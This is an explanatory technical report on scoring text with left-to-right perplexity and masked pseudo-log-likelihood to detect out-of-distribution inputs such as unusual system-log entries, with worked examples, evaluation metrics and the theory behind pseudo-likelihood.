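# Left-to-right likelihood and masked pseudo-likelihood as scores for detecting unusual inputs

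## Unusual inputs and how a score detects them

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, each a word or part of a word, and their probabilities together can give a probability for a whole sentence, report or log entry. A very low value suggests that the text differs from the data the model learned from. Engineers use this score to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the data the engineers treat as normal. The score can come from a left-to-right model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, or from a masked model, which predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

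### Why flag an input at all

Most language systems assume that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as their training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-world assumption, and in practice it often fails. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort news headlines by topic, using about 66,000 headlines in seven topics. They then gave it tweets, film and restaurant reviews, text in other languages, and headlines made of randomly shuffled words. If a hospital's clinical note reached such a classifier by mistake, the classifier would assign it a news topic, because none of its seven possible outputs means "not news".

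The classifier's own confidence is an unreliable way to detect unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. A program trained on Wall Street Journal articles to label words as nouns, verbs and so on had an average confidence of 81% on tweets. Confidence tended to be lower on unusual inputs than on normal ones, so it has some use as a relative score, but a single value is not enough to identify an unusual input. Baran and colleagues want a separate detector alongside the classifier to send suspicious documents to a human reviewer.

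Much smaller mismatches also hurt performance. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on epilepsy specialists' notes to judge whether a patient was free of seizures. Its agreement with human annotators fell by 0.17 on notes by other neurologists in the same health system, and by a further 0.12 on notes by non-neurologists. By most of the similarity measures they tried, the model did better on notes that resembled its training notes.

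Newer and larger models have not outgrown the problem. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real user prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. Across 192 such settings the models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons, on average, to copies whose training prompts matched the test. (Another language model judged the answers, and losing a comparison is a relative disadvantage, which is milder than outright failure.)

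In a system log, an analyst may be looking for the unusual entries themselves, with no classifier to protect. The log records each event on a line, so traces of an intruder's actions appear among ordinary entries. In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) used about 3.2 million entries from a public collection of attack logs; 5.7% of the entries belonged to the attacks. No analyst can read that many entries, and labelled examples of attacks are scarce, so the researchers trained a language model on benign entries alone and looked for entries to which it gave low probability.

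### From token probabilities to perplexity

Suppose a left-to-right model reads the log line "disk check passed", where each word is one token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. All logarithms in this report are natural. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
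| disk | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| check | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| passed | 0.80 | 0.223 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.08 for the whole line. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product, −2.526, which is also the sum of the surprisals with the sign reversed. Dividing the summed surprisal by three gives an average of 0.842 per token, and perplexity is the exponential of this average: exp(0.842) ≈ 2.32. For a sequence of T tokens,

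perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})] ).

If the line instead reads "disk check overwritten" and the last token has probability 0.01, that token's surprisal is 4.605, the line's probability drops to 0.001, and its perplexity is 10. A model that assigned equal probability to each of ten tokens at every position would have the same perplexity.

The averaging matters because log-likelihood falls with every token added. An ordinary sixty-token line with the same average surprisal as "disk check passed" has a log-likelihood of about −50.5, while the unusual three-token line has −6.9. A detector that used the total would flag the long ordinary line and pass the short unusual one. Arora, Huang and He (2021) observed this in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* when their normal texts were full paragraphs and their unusual ones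 were a sentence or two.

Averaging has its own price. Put the one token of surprisal 4.605 into that sixty-token line in place of an average one, and the perplexity rises only from 2.32 to 2.47. A single bad token in a long entry can sink below notice. One answer is to judge tokens separately: *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), a study of logs from vehicle control units, *Good Enough to Learn* (2025)

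 applies a fixed threshold to the perplexity of each token in turn.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) offers a check on whether perplexity tracks distance from the training data. In OLMo, a model whose training corpus is public, the perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occur in that corpus.

### Score, threshold, decision

A detector needs three things: a score for each input, a threshold, and a rule that flags any input whose score lies beyond the threshold. The threshold should come from normal data that the model has not trained on, since training lowers the surprisal of the very lines it uses. Pospieszny, Mormul and colleagues (2025), in *ADALog*, show the procedure on system logs:

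1. Train the model on 70% of the distinct normal lines.
2. Score another 15% and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores, so that one normal line in ten lies above it.
3. Score new lines and flag those above the threshold. For the test they used the last 15% of normal lines together with all the abnormal ones.

The percentile sets the false-alarm rate, which is 10% here. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the more usual setting, which lets 95% of held-out normal inputs pass. Neither setting requires examples of unusual inputs. Both assume that future normal inputs will resemble the held-out sample. If normal inputs change over time, the actual false-alarm rate changes too.

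Even a modest false-alarm rate can overwhelm an analyst. A million log entries with the same share of attacks as Otsu and colleagues' data would include 57,000 attack entries and 943,000 normal ones. A 10% false-alarm rate would produce 94,300 false alarms, so fewer than four in ten alerts would be real even if the detector caught every attack entry.

Hofmann and colleagues define an OOD input as one whose probability density under the distribution of normal inputs falls below a cutoff. This differs from defining it by its source. An intruder's command may match a routine one word for word, and a legitimate event may be so rare that it has very low density. A density score will miss the command and flag the event, however good the model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a score need not be a true probability as long as it puts inputs in the right order.

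### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector when unusual inputs are rare. On the attack logs, for example, a detector that never flags anything is right 94% of the time. Researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unusual inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold changes. This area equals the chance that a random unusual input scores as more unusual than a random normal one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

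Here are ten invented perplexities in order, six from normal lines (N) and four from unusual ones (U).

| Perplexity | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | N | N | N | N | U | N | U | N | U | U |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one normal and one unusual line. The unusual line has the higher perplexity in all but three of them (4.0 is below 4.5 and 9.0, and 7.5 is below 9.0), so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875.

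FPR95 describes a single operating point. It is the share of the other class that the detector wrongly includes when the threshold catches 95% of the target class, and papers differ on which class is the target. Arora and colleagues use the unusual inputs. With only four of them, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold is 4.0 and the detector wrongly flags two of the six normal lines, or 33%. Lang and colleagues, like Hofmann and colleagues, use the normal inputs. Accepting all six normal lines puts the threshold just above 9.0, and the detector wrongly accepts two of the four unusual lines, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50%. Without labelled anomalies, an engineer could set only the second threshold.

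AUROC does not depend on which class counts as positive, but it does depend on the direction of the score. A value below 0.5 means that unusual inputs tend to score as more normal than the normal ones. Otsu and colleagues report one minus the AUROC in such cases, because reversing the rule would work. However, an operator with only benign logs cannot tell that the rule needs reversing.

### Background shift and semantic shift

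Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the label a classifier has to predict, and background features, which do not. An input can be unusual in either. A background shift changes style, domain or vocabulary. For example, when the inputs change from film reviews to book reviews, "movie" becomes "book" but the words of praise stay much the same. A semantic shift brings a new topic or class in a familiar style, as when a customer asks a flight-booking assistant for meal vouchers. A clinical note given to a news classifier involves both shifts.

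Density scores respond to either kind. If the two sets of features are independent, the probability of a text is the product of their probabilities, and so

ln p(text) = ln p(semantic features) + ln p.

A fall in either the semantic or the background term lowers the sum. Background features don't affect a classifier's confidence, because they have the same probability under every label and cancel out when the classifier compares labels. The independence assumption is a simplification, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests a weakness of density scores. In one of their simulations, each artificial example had 40 semantic features and 160 background features. Ordinary variation in that many background features can hide a change in the semantic term.

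Whether flagging a change in background is useful depends on how well the system behind the detector handles that change. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews. It was right 93.8% of the time on film reviews and 94.4% on business reviews, so flagging every business review would have wasted the time of whoever checked the flags. But a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when the sentences came from a different collection, so flagging those sentences would have been useful.

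### The two families of model

Left-to-right (autoregressive) models include the GPT and Qwen families. They predict each token from only the earlier ones, as in the disk example, so multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the sequence's exact probability under the model. Training lowers the average surprisal of the next token, which is what perplexity measures. Otsu and colleagues give a small Qwen model a compressed summary of recent log entries, so that an entry's perplexity depends on what came before it.

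Masked language models, such as BERT, learn to predict hidden tokens. Pospieszny and colleagues hide a random 15% of the tokens in each log line and train a compact relative of BERT to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To score a new line, they hide tokens in the same way and average the surprisals of the hidden tokens. If "check" is hidden, the model can use both "disk" and "passed" to predict it, whereas a left-to-right model can use only the tokens before it. However, multiplying the predicted probabilities does not in general give the probability of the line, because each prediction may depend on tokens that the others are supposed to predict. One substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which is the sum of every token's log-probability given all the others. Masked diffusion models, which are trained across all masking rates (the share of tokens hidden), provide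 a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood.

The choice between the families depends on what each score measures, which is not always the probability of the text, and on how many forward passes, or runs of the network over the input, it requires. It also depends on whether a score closer to the true log-likelihood detects unusual inputs any better, since a detector uses only the order of the scores.

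## Scoring a sequence from left to right

The three probabilities for "disk check passed" multiply to the probability of the whole line because of the chain rule, which follows from the definition of a conditional probability. For two tokens, p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₁, x₂) / p(x₁), so

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁).

Treat the pair as one event, add a third token, and the same definition gives p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁, x₂) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). Repeating the step up to token T gives

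p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}).

A left-to-right model outputs the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the sequence's exact probability under the model. This is true even if the model is badly trained and its distribution fits the data poorly.

### Why the probabilities sum to one

At each position the network ends with a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1 over the vocabulary, the set of tokens it can predict. This makes the probabilities of all sequences of T tokens sum to 1 as well. For any fixed beginning, the last factor sums to 1 over the possible last tokens, which leaves the sum of the probabilities of all sequences of T − 1 tokens. Repeating this step removes every factor and leaves a total of 1, so there is no separate normalising constant to compute.

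Texts vary in length, so the vocabulary also needs an end token, and the probability of a complete text includes the probability of stopping where it does. A model can still give some of its probability to sequences that never end, as Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) show in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. One of their toy models gives "a" probability 0.7 and the end token 0.1, both at the start and after every "a". The remaining 0.2 goes to "b", after which the text can never stop. The only finite texts with any probability are therefore runs of n a's, each with probability 0.7ⁿ × 0.1. These probabilities sum to 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3, and the other two thirds go to sequences that never end. Du and colleagues prove that transformer language models, such as the GPT and Qwen families, never lose probability in this way.

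Many scores omit the end token. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) leaves both the start and end markers out of its perplexity counts. Without the end token, the product is the probability that a text begins with these tokens. This makes truncated text harder to detect, because the truncated log line "disk check" scores 0.10 no matter how rarely a line stops there.

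Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022), in *ProGen2*, apply the same formula beyond language, to proteins, adding tokens to mark the two ends of each chain of amino acids. They train the model on each protein both forwards and reversed. The chain rule holds in either direction, but a trained model may give different scores in the two directions.

### All the conditionals in one pass

A transformer computes its output at each position through attention, a weighted mix of information from other positions. A causal mask sets the weights on all later positions to zero. The output at "disk" therefore cannot depend on "check", so the model can use that output to predict "check" without access to the answer.

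| Input position | Tokens that can affect the output | Prediction used in the score |
|---|---|---|
| start token | start token | "disk", 0.20 |
| disk | start token, disk | "check", 0.50 |
| check | start token, disk, check | "passed", 0.80 |

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents an open-source evaluation program, gives the procedure:

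1. Put the start token in front of the text and drop the last token, which has no successor to predict.
2. Run the network once. It returns a row of raw scores for each input position, with one entry per vocabulary token.
3. Turn each row into log-probabilities.
4. From each row take the entry for the token that actually comes next, and add these entries up.

A left-to-right model can score a text in a single forward pass because the whole text is already available. Generating text takes a pass for each new token, because the model must produce each token before using it as input.

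The same procedure can score a log entry given earlier ones. The earlier entries go before the new one, and the sum covers only the rows that predict the new entry. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may cut the text differently if it processes the two parts separately rather than together. The model may then receive a kind of sequence that was rare in its training data.

### The start token

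Without a start token, "disk" is not scored and the table loses its first row. The perplexity of the line drops from 2.32 to (0.50 × 0.80)^(−1/2) = 1.58. An odd first word could then raise the perplexity only by making later words harder to predict. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for Perplexity*, the documentation for a common scoring tool, lists the start token as an option that is on by default.

Salazar and colleagues put GPT-2's end-of-text marker before each sentence because it worked better than alternatives such as a full stop. The first factor is then the probability that a new document begins with the sentence's first word. This may not suit a log entry from the middle of a stream, for which the actual preceding entries are a more natural context.

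### Texts longer than the context window

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take at once. For the largest GPT-2, the limit is 1,024. The simplest way to score a longer text is to cut it into blocks and add up their log-likelihoods. *Lessons from the Trenches* gives the example of a 4,500-token document, which a window of 2,048 splits into three blocks. The first prediction in the second block has just one token of context, although 2,048 tokens came before it in the document. The sum therefore only approximates the chain-rule total, and it usually makes the text look more unusual than the true total would. *Shortformer* (2020) named this effect the early token curse.

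A sliding window reduces the problem. It moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and each run scores only the new tokens, using the older ones as context. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares the two methods for GPT-2 large on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 19.44 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with a stride of 512, which gives each token scored after the first window at least 512 tokens of context.

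A shorter stride gives tokens more context but takes more forward passes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed a public contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Replacing separate 1,024-token blocks with a stride of 64 took 16 times as many forward passes and lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte, about a fifth of the total improvement from the contest's baseline to its best verified entry, without changing the model. The gain is smaller with larger windows. In *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), replacing separate blocks with a sliding window lowered the perplexity of a model with a 3,072-token window from 18.67 to 17.95.

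Splitting a long text into pieces can work much better than giving a model inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Train Short, Test Long* reports results for a model trained on 512-token inputs that marks word positions with the sinusoidal signals of the original transformer. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 20.05 with 512-token inputs to 406 with 15,512-token inputs. The perplexity of a second model, which handles position by weakening attention with distance, fell from 19.73 to 18.31 over the same range. A detector built on the sinusoidal model would flag nearly any long document, regardless of its content.

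Some tools truncate long inputs. Hugging Face's perplexity metric, for example, cuts any input at the model's maximum length, so nothing unusual after that point can affect the score. The held-out normal data used to set the threshold must be scored with the same start token, window and stride as the inputs being tested. Switching from blocks to a sliding window after setting the threshold would lower the scores of most long inputs, and the detector would miss some unusual ones.

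### Total or average

Perplexity corrects the total log-likelihood for length, but this correction lets added text make an input look more normal. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a perplexity of 17.21 for a short, meaningful chat message. Adding a long run of nonsense words in front of the message lowered the perplexity to 5.85. The paper attributes the drop to length, but length alone can't explain it. Most of the terms in the new average come from the nonsense words, so those words must have been easy to predict, as they would be if they repeated. An intruder could likewise lower a command's perplexity by padding it with predictable text. Padding at the end cannot raise the total log-likelihood, because each added token has a probability of at most 1.

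### Surprisal falls along the text

Early tokens have higher expected surprisal in a left-to-right model, so averaging over tokens does not make the scores of short and long texts comparable. Salazar and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives "San" a surprisal of 7.749 when it opens a text and "Francisco" only 0.944 when it follows. The first token contributes nearly nine tenths of the total, and this ordinary name has a perplexity of exp(8.693/2) ≈ 77.

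Salazar and colleagues plotted GPT-2's average surprisal at each position in transcribed audiobook speech. The curve starts very high at the first token, which has no context, then falls steeply, and later more gradually. They describe its shape as an inverse power law.

More context cannot increase the average surprisal of an ideal predictor, which could always ignore the extra context. How quickly surprisal falls depends largely on the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained transformers from scratch and measured the average surprisal after n tokens of context. In the early part of the curve, it fell in proportion to n^(−0.325) on simple children's stories and n^(−0.265) on Wikipedia articles, so doubling the context cut surprisal by about a fifth and a sixth, respectively. Three variants of the transformer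 gave consistent exponents on the stories. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that in many texts each character keeps getting easier to predict up to at least 10,000 characters of context.

If the Wikipedia exponent held at every position from 1 to 160, the average surprisal over the first 10 positions would be 1.95 times the average over all 160. A 160-token text with a perplexity of 20 would then have a perplexity of about 340 over its first 10 tokens. Real curves may not follow the power law that closely, but *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) scored well-written Wikipedia sentences and also found that perplexity tended to fall with length. Perplexity varied widely among sentences under 25 tokens, probably in part because an average over few tokens is noisier. With a single threshold for all lengths, many of the false alarms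 will be short inputs.

One remedy is to leave out the opening tokens. *Ask a Local* (2025), which describes a detector of false statements in models' answers, skips up to five tokens at the start of each question when calculating the normal range of perplexity. Skipping tokens in the score itself would also discard any evidence they held. Another option is to divide the total by something that grows more slowly than length. Translation systems often use length raised to a power of about 0.6, and Salazar and colleagues suspect this works because it matches the falling curve. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents would imply powers of about 0.68 and 0.74 if the power law held throughout. An engineer with enough normal data could instead compare each input only with normal inputs of similar length.

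Salazar and colleagues hid one token at a time and measured its surprisal under BERT given all the others, averaging over 189 utterances of 19 tokens each. BERT's curve, by contrast, was nearly flat, because a token near the beginning has about as much context as one near the end, but on the opposite side. The version of BERT that distinguishes capitals had a spike at the first word, where the transcripts have a lower-case letter instead of the usual capital. All the versions had a spike at the last word before the final full stop. The recording software had cut the speech at pauses, so that word often did not end a sentence.

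This matters for finding a single odd token. A surprisal of 7 would stand out anywhere on a flat curve, but on GPT-2's curve it may be ordinary at the first token and highly unusual at the fifteenth. A fixed per-token threshold, like the one the vehicle-log study used, will therefore tend to flag harmless openings or miss odd words later on, unless earlier entries supply context. Subtracting the average surprisal of normal texts at the same position would remove much of the problem. Salazar and colleagues propose looking for spikes in BERT's scores to find disfluent words, but they did not test this as a detector. The two spikes in their own curve support the idea, since both came from real mismatches between the transcripts and ordinary writing.

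### Perplexities from different tokenizers

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one model reads the line "disk check overwritten" as three tokens, with the invented probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.01. A second model gives the first two words the same probabilities but splits "overwritten" into "over", "writ" and "ten", with probabilities 0.02, 0.625 and 0.80. These three multiply to 0.01, so both models give the line a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 10 under the first model but about 4 under the second, which averages over five tokens instead of three.

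| | Three tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 6.908 | 6.908 |
| Average per token | 2.303 | 1.382 |
| Perplexity | 10.0 | 3.98 |
| Perplexity per word | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.453 | 0.453 |

The second model looks far less surprised, but only because it divides the same total by five instead of three. The last two rows divide by something that belongs to the text. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) uses the number of words. Logs, program code and Chinese have no obvious word boundaries, so researchers more often count bytes, the units in which a computer stores text (22 for this line):

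bits per byte = total surprisal / (number of bytes × ln 2).

The choice of tokenizer can change perplexity substantially. In the contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar studied, tokens averaged about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. At the contest's baseline of 1.2244 bits per byte, perplexity per token would be about 7.7 with the smaller vocabulary and about 23 with the larger one.

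*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that untrained models can differ in bits per byte. If a model gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability, a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, such models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The paper also proves that no measure can give all untrained models the same score, give identical predictions identical scores, and reserve the best score for the true distribution. Bits per byte meets the last two conditions but not the first, so part of a model's advantage may come from its tokenizer. In addition, a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so a single threshold in bits per byte would treat the two languages differently.

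The chain rule gives the exact probability of one token sequence, but only a lower bound on the probability of the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in other ways. The three-token model, for example, also gives some probability to the sequence "over", "writ", "ten" if those pieces are in its vocabulary, even though its tokenizer never produces that split. The probability of the written line is the sum over all possible splits, which *Training a Tokenizer for Free* calls infeasible to compute.

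Differences in scale between models do not affect AUROC, but a threshold does not carry over from one model to another. *Ask a Local* therefore rescales each model's perplexities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on text that it assumes to be normal.

The choice of divisor can change how even a single model ranks inputs, because tokenizers tend to cut rare strings into more pieces. Suppose the five-token model also reads a routine line of 22 bytes as three tokens, with a perplexity of 5. The routine line is the more unusual of the two by perplexity (5 against 3.98) but the more normal by bits per byte (0.317 against 0.453).

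## Pseudo-likelihood: scoring each token from all the others

To score a whole text with a masked language model such as BERT, the usual method is to hide each token in turn and sum the log-probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. This sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). Researchers often use it like a left-to-right log-likelihood, which is also a sum of token log-probabilities, but the PLL scores each token given all the others rather than only those before it.

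### From tomato plants to BERT

The statistician Julian Besag introduced pseudo-likelihood in 1975 for data in which neighbouring observations affect each other. His 1974 paper mentions a disease that insects carry between tomato plants, so that infected plants cluster. The probability of a given pattern of infection across a whole field is hard to compute, but the probability that one plant is infected, given the state of the others, is much easier to write down in terms of a few unknown parameters. Besag proposed choosing the parameters that maximise the sum, over all the plants, of the log probability of each plant's observed state given the others.

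*Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010* (Green, 2011) reproduces the original page, where Besag notes that the sum is not the true log-likelihood unless the observations are completely independent. Green adds that the product of the conditionals is "evidently not the joint probability of anything!"

Besag developed pseudo-likelihood to estimate parameters, which means comparing different parameter values on one set of data. A detector holds the parameters fixed and compares different texts. Pseudo-likelihood may work well for estimation and still rank texts in the wrong order, so Besag's theory gives little reason to trust it for detection.

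Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, connected pseudo-likelihood to BERT, which is trained to raise the log-probability of hidden tokens given visible ones. They suggested ranking sentences of equal length by the sum of BERT's raw scores for each hidden token, but did not test this. PLL hides one token at a time, while BERT's training hides several, so the model usually has somewhat more context when scoring a text than it had in training.

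The first tests came from speech recognition, where a recogniser produces several candidate transcripts for each recording and a language model's score helps to choose among them. Shin, Lee and Jung (2019), in *Effective Sentence Scoring Method using Bidirectional Language Model for Speech Recognition*, trained two small transformers with almost the same architecture on the same text, one to predict the next word and the other to predict hidden words. On clear recordings, the recogniser alone got 7.26% of words wrong. The left-to-right model reduced this to 6.11% and the masked model to 5.65%. The masked model helped most with short sentences and with errors near the start, where a left-to-right model has little context.

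Salazar and colleagues then scored the same candidates with large pretrained models. GPT-2 reached 5.30%, a BERT of similar size 5.25%, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on about nine times as much text, 5.05%. The three models had different training data, so Shin and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that context on both sides helps.

### Computing PLL and pseudo-perplexity

For a text x of T tokens, write x₋ₜ for the text with token t hidden. Then

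PLL(x) = ln p(x₁ | x₋₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₋₂) + … + ln p(x_T | x₋T),

pseudo-perplexity = exp( −PLL(x) / T ).

Salazar and colleagues define pseudo-perplexity for a whole collection of texts, by adding up all the PLLs and dividing by the total number of tokens. The procedure for a single text is:

1. Split the text into tokens and add the markers that the model expects at the start and end.
2. Make T copies of the text. In each copy, replace a different token with the model's mask token.
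3. Run the network on every copy and read the log-probability of the original token at the masked position.
4. Add up the T log-probabilities, leaving out the start and end markers.

The mask is necessary because a model that can see the token could copy it. PLL takes a lot of compute because each token is masked in a separate copy of the text, so a text of T tokens needs T forward passes, although some approximations need less compute.

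Here is the log line "disk check passed" again, with invented probabilities.

| Hidden token | Visible tokens | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| disk | check, passed | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| check | disk, passed | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| passed | disk, check | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The PLL is −0.839 and the pseudo-perplexity is exp(0.839/3) ≈ 1.32, compared with a left-to-right log-likelihood of −2.526 and a perplexity of 2.32 for the same line. The last token has the same probability under both scores because nothing follows it. The probability of "Disk" rises from 0.20 to 0.60 because the model now conditions on the later tokens, which show that a check passed.

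Salazar and colleagues found that negative PLL grows almost linearly with text length, so dividing by T works better for PLL than for a left-to-right score, where surprisal falls as the text goes on. PLL values, like perplexities, are not comparable between models with different tokenizers, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Words split into several tokens also distort PLL. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still evaluates masked models by PLL but uses extra masks for that reason.

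### Why PLL is not a log-probability

The exponentials of PLLs generally don't add up to 1 over all texts of a given length, as probabilities do. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) describes a language with two letters and texts of two tokens, in which "aa" has probability 0.97 and the other three texts have probability 0.01 each. If one token is "b", the other is equally likely to be "a" or "b". If one token is "a", the other is "a" with probability 97/98. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities for each text gives the third column below.

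| Text | True probability | exp(PLL) | exp(PLL) divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.97 | 0.980 | 0.790 |
| ab | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| ba | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| bb | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Total | 1 | 1.240 | 1 |

Dividing the pseudo-likelihoods by their total makes them add up to 1 but does not recover the true probabilities. The text "bb" gets 20 times its true probability, and "ab" gets less than half of its true probability. The two are equally rare in the language, yet their pseudo-likelihoods differ by a factor of 49.

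Nobody can compute the total for real text, because a vocabulary of 28,000 tokens already gives about 22 trillion sequences of three tokens. Salazar and colleagues point out that texts of the same length share the same total, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But the total depends on length, so this argument doesn't cover a detector that compares a short log entry with a long one.

Wang and Cho originally made a stronger claim for the score by describing BERT as a Markov random field, a model that multiplies scores for parts of a text and divides by the total to get a joint distribution. BERT's prediction for a hidden token would then be the conditional probability under that distribution, and the sum of its scores would be a log-probability apart from an unknown constant.

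Cho, in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, withdrew the claim after colleagues found an error. Each token is the target of one prediction and part of the visible context for all the others, so its conditional probability in the random field depends on all of those predictions together. In the two-letter language, for example, the true probability that the first token is "a" when the second is "b" is one half, but the last column of the table gives only 0.004/(0.004 + 0.202), or 2%. Cho adds that there may be no joint distribution from which BERT's predictions can easily be derived.

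The score can still be useful despite this correction. *MIMEx* (Lin and Jabri, 2023) argues that a proxy for novelty does not require a random field. It rewards simulated robots for reaching sequences of observations that a masked model predicts badly, and these robots outperformed those using three other exploration methods on all eight manipulation tasks. The model hides 70% of each sequence and keeps learning as the robot explores, so the result supports masked prediction as a rough signal of novelty more than it supports PLL itself.

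### Conditionals that fit no single distribution

The conditionals in the two-letter language agree with each other because they all come from one joint distribution. A trained masked model's conditionals are not guaranteed to agree. Young, Chen and You (2023) explain why in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* by counting probabilities. If a text has two tokens, each "yes" or "no", there are four possible texts. Three probabilities fix the joint distribution, since the four must sum to 1. A left-to-right model outputs exactly three free numbers: the probability that the first token is "yes", and the probability that the second is "yes" after each of the two possible first tokens. These three numbers therefore always define one joint distribution.

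For two tokens with two possible values each, a masked model outputs four free numbers, because it predicts each token from each value of the other. Nothing in its architecture makes the fourth agree with the other three. For a text of T tokens, a masked model that hides one token at a time has nearly T times as many free numbers as a joint distribution over those tokens. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an extreme made-up case in which the probability of "yes yes" is 0.81 when calculated from the second word to the first and 0.01 when calculated from the first to the second.

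To measure the problem in real models, Young and colleagues used sets of four word pairs, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs", that could fill the same place in a sentence. If a joint distribution exists, then

p(cats | Brown) / p(dogs | Brown) = p(Brown cats) / p(Brown dogs),

and the same holds for the other conditionals. There are therefore two ways to work out how much more likely "Brown cats" is than "White dogs", one through "Brown dogs" and one through "White cats", and they must give the same answer. This ties the eight conditionals together, so any seven of them determine the eighth.

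The researchers compared the calculated value with the model's own on 7,431 such sets from web text. The two log-probabilities differed by 0.836 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.792 for the larger one, so one probability was more than twice the other. The researchers describe their way of collecting the word pairs as somewhat unprincipled, so the exact figures may not generalise. The problem seems to persist in larger models. When the researchers masked different parts of the input, UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, changed its answer to 14% of multiple-choice questions on average.

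Torroba Hennigen and Kim tested BERT more directly. They hid two tokens in a sentence and built several joint distributions over the pair, each of which took more than 28,000 runs of the model per sentence. If BERT's conditionals are consistent, one of the methods reconstructs their joint distribution exactly, so the conditionals of the result should match BERT's. They did not match in any of eight settings, which suggests that no joint distribution has BERT's conditionals. The table shows the perplexity of two adjacent hidden tokens under three other constructions, for sentences from a language-inference dataset.

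| Joint distribution over the two tokens | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| Each token predicted with both hidden | 74.68 | 104.12 |
| exp(PLL) divided by its total | 126.05 | 93.33 |
| Distribution whose conditionals are closest to BERT's | 21.59 | 15.64 |

In five of the eight settings, normalised PLL did worse than even the first method, which assumes that the two tokens are independent. The closest-fitting distribution did best in all eight. BERT's conditionals therefore contain much of the information needed for a good joint distribution, but multiplying them together is a poor way to extract it.

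*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) treats BERT as a dependency network, a set of separately learned conditionals that may violate Bayes' rule. Recent models are still dependency networks in this sense. In *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026), Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of a short block of text changed when Dream, a masked diffusion model, revealed the block's tokens in different orders. A consistent model would show no change, but Dream's deviation was 0.18 to 0.59 bits (0.12 to 0.41 nats).

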